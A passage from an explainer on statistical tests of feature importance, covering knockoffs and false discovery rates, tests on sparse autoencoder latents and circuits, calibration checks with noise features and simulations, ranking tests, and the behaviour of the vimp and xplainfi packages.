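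The extra 1 in the formula means the method selects either nothing or at least $1/q$ features, which is 10 at an FDR of 10% and 20 at 5%. Knockoffs are therefore useless when only one of 1,000 features is important, although a randomization test with 20,000 draws could find it. The copies are also random, so a second run can select different features.

Like the conditional randomization test, the knockoff method requires no knowledge of how the outcome depends on the features. But the analyst has to know the joint distribution of all the features, not just how the tested feature depends on the others. Researchers know this distribution when they control the features themselves, as in the genetic crossing experiments that *Panning for Gold* mentions. In a British study of Crohn's disease, where the features were genetic variants, knockoffs yielded twice as many discoveries as the original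 analysis.

Near-duplicates are still a problem. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.99, the standard construction gives each one a copy whose correlation with the original is at least 0.98. The original and its copy are then almost equally useful to the model, so $W_j$ is mostly noise. The simplest version of the construction uses the same setting for every feature, so a single pair of near-duplicates makes every copy too similar to its original.

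### Testing features inside a language model

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, face the same problem with much longer lists of features. A language model represents text as vectors of numbers called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary. Latents often match something a person can recognize, such as a particular word or grammatical structure. With tens of thousands of latents, many will correlate with any given label by chance.

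Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to this problem in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, using an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, a filter that doesn't use the labels, and fitted a penalized logistic regression to those latents and their knockoff copies. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

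The paper says researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". This is wrong, because the 10% limits only the *average* share over many repetitions, not the share on this list. By the formula in step 4, at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ below the negative cutoff. If 11 useless latents landed there, about 12 probably landed above the positive cutoff. But a useless latent is equally likely to land on either side, so chance could easily have put anywhere from 4 to 23 above the positive cutoff. False positives could therefore make up 3% to 18% of the list, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

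The 10% is probably only approximate, because the copies aren't fully interchangeable with the original latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies with a formula for normally distributed features, but many latents are zero on most inputs. The latent with the third-highest $W_j$, for example, was active on only 5% of the sentences, whereas a copy from this formula is almost never exactly zero.

The paper also concludes that the 75% of latents that weren't selected carry no relevant signal, but failing to be selected doesn't show that. Their $W_j$ averaged 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. If they were all useless, the average should be slightly negative, because the selection removed only high values. Some of them probably carry information about sentiment.

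Even a correct selection shows only that a latent helps predict the label when the other 511 are known. To find out whether the language model uses the latent, researchers have to change the latent's value and see whether the model's output changes.

### Testing the inputs to a single prediction

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) controls the FDR for explanations of individual predictions. It tests whether the model's output is surprisingly high compared with what the model would produce if plausible substitutes replaced part of the input. A feature the model relies on can therefore fail the test if its value in this case is ordinary. The paper doesn't test conditional independence, because a neural network's output is a fixed function of its inputs and nearly any change to an input changes the output slightly.

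The Interpretability Randomization Test draws many substitutes for each part of the input and applies BH to the p-values. The One-Shot Feature Test draws one substitute, records how much the output falls, and uses the knockoff cutoff. Its guarantee requires independent features or test statistics. When several parts of each input are tested, the FDR is guaranteed only to stay below the target multiplied by the number of parts, so a 20% target with five parts per image gives a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee.

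In simulations with a 20% target, the FDR was at most 14% for the randomization test and at most 21% for the one-shot test. In one setting, the randomization test found 39% of the important features and the one-shot test found 84%. The number of draws probably explains much of this gap. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so BH rejects nothing unless at least five of every 100 tests reach it, and only about five could.

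Burns and colleagues then ran the one-shot test on an image classifier, using another network to fill in the missing parts of each picture. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images. It selected one patch of empty sky next to an airship because the filled-in version looked unrealistic and lowered the classifier's confidence. On 1,000 movie reviews, with BERT as the classifier and a 15% target, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "disappointed".

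### Comparing findings with a random baseline

Correcting for multiple tests removes findings caused by chance, but some misleading findings have other causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates both kinds in a BERT model with random weights. The experiment correlated patterns in the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 movie-review sentences. Without a correction, some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but according to the paper, they would probably not survive Bonferroni or BH.

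The second kind is harder to remove. A simple classifier trained on the same random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because the activations still depend on which words are in the sentence. The information is therefore real, but the network did nothing to extract it. The paper changes the null hypothesis to account for this, comparing the trained network's result with results from the same network with random weights. For such classifiers, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable latents even for random networks.

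*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends a similar baseline for circuits, which are sets of model components that researchers believe produce a particular behavior. The researcher disables the circuit, measures how much the behavior degrades, and compares that with the effect of disabling random sets of the same size.

If the circuit does more damage than all of 199 random sets, its rank gives a p-value of 0.005. This is enough for one circuit chosen in advance, but a researcher who screens 1,000 candidates with BH at 5% and expects to find only one needs about 20,000 random sets for each. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among thousands of neurons as an open problem for statisticians.

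## Checking that the tests work and reporting the results

The corrections in the last two sections assume that the p-values are valid. An analyst can check their validity by running the same tests where the null hypothesis is true by construction.

### Add noise features

The simplest check is to add pure-noise features and test them along with the real ones. With 20 noise features at the 5% level, before any correction, about one should come out significant. If the tests are valid and independent, four or more will be significant only about 1.6% of the time, so a count that high strongly suggests a problem. A count of zero means little, because such tests produce it 36% of the time.

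One batch of 20 is not very sensitive, because a test that really rejects 10% of the time reaches four or more rejections in only 13% of checks. With ten fresh batches, a valid test averages 10 rejections out of 200. A cutoff of 16 rejections then flags a valid test about 4% of the time and one that rejects 10% of the time about 86% of the time. These figures are rough because the batches share the same outcomes and so are not fully independent.

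A shuffled copy of a real column makes a realistic noise feature, but an easy one, because it is unrelated to everything else. For a harder case, the analyst can take a real feature, such as a kidney measurement, and add random noise to it. The new column adds nothing once the original is known, so its leave-one-out null is true. (Its keep-one-in and Shapley nulls are false if the original matters.)

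If a test rejects too many unrelated noise features, the analyst has usually scored a model on its own training cases or used a paired standard error that shrinks toward zero when a feature's importance is zero. Dropping a column may also change how the algorithm builds its model, which is probably why a noise feature got a p-value of $2 \times 10^{-33}$ in Burk and colleagues' leave-one-out example. If the test rejects too often only among correlated noise features, the likely cause is poor substitutes for the features' values or a model that spreads weight over correlated features.

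The cause can also be a bug. The changelog for mlr-org's xplainfi package describes an error that reused a single random draw for every row of data. Fixing it made the conditional SAGE scores of noise features substantially less inflated.

### Shuffle the outcome

Shuffling the outcome column breaks its link to every feature, so every null hypothesis is true. The analyst then reruns the whole analysis and checks that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or lean toward 1. With 37 features and 20 shuffles, at most about 37 of the 740 p-values should be below 0.05. The p-values from one shuffle depend on each other, so several shuffles are better than one.

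If the p-values cluster near 0, the test has failed the check, often because the analyst selected features or tuned models on the same cases later used for the test. To catch this, the analyst has to repeat the selection after each shuffle. P-values that cluster near 1 mean that the test is conservative and loses power, for example because the full model has larger errors than the reduced one.

The smallest p-values are worth checking separately, because BH uses cutoffs far below 0.05 when the list is long. Checking that about one p-value in 1,000 is below 0.001 takes thousands of p-values.

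This check can't reveal when a useless feature gets importance from a useful one, because no feature is useful after the shuffle. It is also an unfair test of sample splitting with R-squared, since that method breaks down when the features together predict nothing. Noise features are the better check there, because the real features keep their signal.

### Simulate data with a known answer

A simulation based on the analyst's own data takes more work but checks more:

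1. Choose a few features to make useless, and fit a model to the real data without them.
2. Keep the real feature values, but replace each outcome with the model's prediction plus a prediction error drawn at random from the other cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, draw it with the predicted probability.
3. Run the full analysis, including any tuning, and record the rejections and intervals.
4. Repeat with new outcomes a few hundred times.

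The excluded features now have a true leave-one-out score of zero and keep their real correlations with the other features. With 200 repeats, a valid 5% test will usually reject the null hypothesis for a useless feature in 2% to 8% of them. A higher rate probably has the same causes as before. If the intervals for the useful features miss their true scores too often, the fitted models are probably too far from the best predictors.

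The simulation also shows how often the test detects a feature of a given importance, which helps readers interpret a nonsignificant result. However, because a fitted model generated the outcomes, an algorithm of the same kind will learn them unusually easily. It is better to generate the outcomes with one kind of model and analyze them with another.

### Rerun with other random splits

Changing the random seed should not change the conclusions. If a feature is significant with some seeds and not with others, its p-value is near the cutoff, the number of random draws is too small, or sample splitting is adding noise. The analyst should then combine the p-values from the different seeds with a rule chosen in advance, such as the ones Dai and colleagues use, and never pick the seed with the best result.

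Rerunning the tests with a different algorithm is a stricter check. Williamson (2025) gives an example in *Introduction to vimp*, a guide to his R package for the tests he and his colleagues developed. He tries to predict which HIV strains resist the antibody VRC01, and the test of one viral subtype's importance gives a p-value of 0.039 with random forests and 0.40 with linear regression. He used only two folds to save time, so part of the difference may come from how the data were split.

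### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to know what each p-value refers to. Here is an invented example with 20,000 hospital stays:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | The population, not one fitted model |
| Measure | Leave-one-out score in AUC |
| Null hypothesis | Removing blood lactate does not lower the best possible AUC |
| Score and 95% interval | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.062) |
| Raw p-value | 0.00025 |
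| Adjusted p-value | 0.009, by Holm |
| Family of tests | All 37 features, listed before the analysis |
| Splits or draws | 11 random sample splits, with the median p-value multiplied by 11/6 |
| Calibration check | 9 of 200 noise features rejected at the 5% level |

A finding could be reported as "Blood lactate improves the prediction of death beyond the other 36 features, with an estimated gain in AUC of 0.040 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.062; Holm-adjusted p = 0.009; 37 features tested)."

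A report of a non-finding could read, "We did not detect a gain from magnesium (estimate 0.004, 95% interval 0 to 0.026; Holm-adjusted p = 1), but the data are compatible with a gain of up to 0.026."

### Common misreadings

**A non-significant result doesn't show that a feature is unimportant.** Williamson's guide opens with a simulated dataset of 1,000 cases in which the tested feature has a p-value of 0.095. The feature's true importance, known from the formula that generated the data, is about 0.16 in R-squared, or roughly a sixth of the variance. To argue that a feature is negligible, the analyst has to show that the whole confidence interval for its importance lies below the smallest gain that would matter.

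**A small p-value does not mean a large effect.** In one of Burk's examples, shuffling $x_1$ lowers R-squared by 1.62, while shuffling $x_2$ lowers it by 0.0011, about 1,500 times less. The p-value for $x_2$ is still 0.004, even though $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known.

A significant importance score does not show that a feature causes the outcome. For example, being on a ventilator predicts death in intensive care because doctors ventilate the sickest patients. A significant score for ventilation would not show that removing the ventilator helps anyone.

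### Intervals for selected features only

Many reports give confidence intervals only for the features that passed. These features passed partly because their estimates were too high, so their ordinary 95% intervals miss the true value more than 5% of the time. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, BH at 5% found about 11 real features and 0.6 useless ones. By the same calculation, about 15% of the intervals for these features would miss the true value.

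The false coverage rate is the expected share of the reported intervals that miss their true values, counted as zero if there are none. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a way to control it in 2005. If BH at level $\alpha$ selects $R$ of $m$ features, each reported interval gets the confidence level

$$1 - \frac{R\alpha}{m}$$

With 12 features selected out of 1,000, the confidence level is 99.94%. The intervals then extend 3.43 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and only about 2.5% of them would miss the true value. The change is small when few features are tested. In the vaccine trial, BH selected two of the six covariates by keep-one-in importance, so their intervals should be at the 98.3% level.

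The analyst can also report intervals for every tested feature, which is good practice anyway. But if readers look only at the top few, they are selecting features themselves, and the same problem arises.

### Testing the order of features

A claim that one feature ranks above another needs its own test. Neuhof and Benjamini compare every pair of features with paired t-tests on their case-by-case scores, and correct the p-values with Holm's procedure or a bootstrap version. The results give each feature a range of ranks. For example, if blood pressure is one of ten features and scores significantly above six of the others and significantly below one, its true rank is between 2 and 4, inclusive.

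At the 90% level, there is at least a 90% chance that *all* the ranges contain the true ranks, so the guarantee still holds for any features a reader picks out after seeing the results. The analyst can also list every feature whose range reaches the top five. That list has at least a 90% chance of containing the whole true top five, although it may include more than five features.

The guarantee requires 1,332 one-sided tests for 37 features. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ranges built for 90% coverage held almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The true rank here is the rank a feature would have for one fitted model with unlimited test cases. Neuhof and Benjamini extend the method to retraining by treating each retrained model's scores as one observation, but models trained on overlapping data are not independent, so those ranges are probably too narrow.

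In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker test only the top of the list, which gives them more power. They compare the top feature with each of the others and keep the largest p-value, because the top feature must rank above all of them. Each p-value accounts for the top feature having been chosen because it scored highest. If the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test is an ordinary z-test of the difference between the two scores, with a cutoff of 1.96 for a 5% error rate.

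If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the next one against everything below it, and continues until a test fails. With probability at least 95%, the features that passed are all in the correct order. Another version checks whether the top $K$ features are the right set, in any order, for a $K$ chosen beforehand.

Features A and B from the first section show how much data this can take. Their scores differ by 0.010, and the gains per case have standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.04. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for the number of cases needed is

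$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.010}\right)^2 (0.30^2 + 0.04^2) \approx 3{,}500$$

compared with the 400 in the example. Even then, the test would succeed only about half the time if the true difference were 0.010.

The proof assumes independent, unbiased and normally distributed scores with known variances. Leave-one-out scores share a full model and test cases, so they aren't independent. In experiments on SHAP values for individual predictions, the error rates stayed at or below their targets even for a version with correlated scores. The rankings were often unstable. For more than a quarter of the inputs in a data set of German credit applicants, the test at the 5% level could not confirm even the top feature. This instability comes from the random sampling inside SHAP, so more sampling can reduce it. Goldwasser and Hooker give algorithms that keep sampling until the top features pass the test,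 and that adjust for repeated testing.

Ties are a problem for any ranking. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) assumes that no two of the top features are tied, so exact duplicate features violate its assumption. Neuhof and Benjamini allow ties by giving tied features the same range of ranks.

### What the software does

The R package vimp runs the sample-splitting test of Williamson and colleagues. By default, its function *cv_vim* uses five folds per model, splits the sample and tests against zero, but the user can set a positive threshold instead. Turning off sample splitting, which the bootstrap option requires, makes the test invalid for truly useless features.

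Each *vimp* call tests one feature or group and draws its own random split, which helps by making the p-values less dependent. Williamson's *vimp* lists 47 functions, but none is for multiple testing. `merge_vim` collects the results, mostly for plotting, and the user has to adjust the p-values separately, for example with R's `p.adjust`. `average_vim` averages estimates from independent groups, so using it on repeated splits of the same data would give a standard error that shrinks with every extra split.

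The package replaces negative estimates with zero by default, so a printed 0 may be a negative estimate that was replaced. In Williamson's linear-regression example, 16 of the 17 HIV features have an estimate of exactly 0. For one of them, the standard error and p-value imply that the original estimate was about −0.13.

The intervals can mislead too. In the simulated example with a p-value of 0.095, the printed 95% interval is 0.013 to 0.242, which excludes zero although the test did not reject. The package computed this interval on the logit scale, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ for a score $s$, where zero corresponds to $-\infty$, so an interval for a positive estimate can never include zero. For small scores the interval can also be very wide. An HIV feature with a score of 0.017 and a standard error of 0.066 has a printed interval from 0.000008 to 0.97, while the ordinary interval would be −0.11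 to 0.15. The changelog in CRAN's *vimp 2.3.6* lists the logit scale as the default, but the manual page for *cv_vim* lists the original scale, so users should set the scale themselves.

The Python version (Williamson, *Python/vimpy*) also tests one feature at a time and leaves the multiple-testing correction to the user. As of September 2025, its code had not changed since May 2022, according to the software index ecosyste.ms.

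The R package xplainfi covers more measures and is under active development; mlr-org (2026) released version 1.2.0 in July. It returns scores without intervals or p-values unless the user asks for them. Since February 2026 it can adjust p-values by BH, Holm and other methods, but by default it doesn't. Only the Bonferroni option also widens the intervals, so a user who selects features with BH has to raise the confidence level manually. Its tests are two-sided by default, so a feature can be significant because it makes predictions worse.

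The same release raised xplainfi's default number of repeats from 1 to 30. In *Package 'xplainfi'*, Burk recommends the Fisher permutation test for the knockoff-based test and says that validity is guaranteed only with a single train-test split. Cross-validation may affect coverage because the training sets overlap.

Some newer tools have multiple-testing correction built in. The Python feature-importance package fdfi has returned adjusted p-values alongside its intervals since April if the user names a correction method, according to its *Changelog* (2026).
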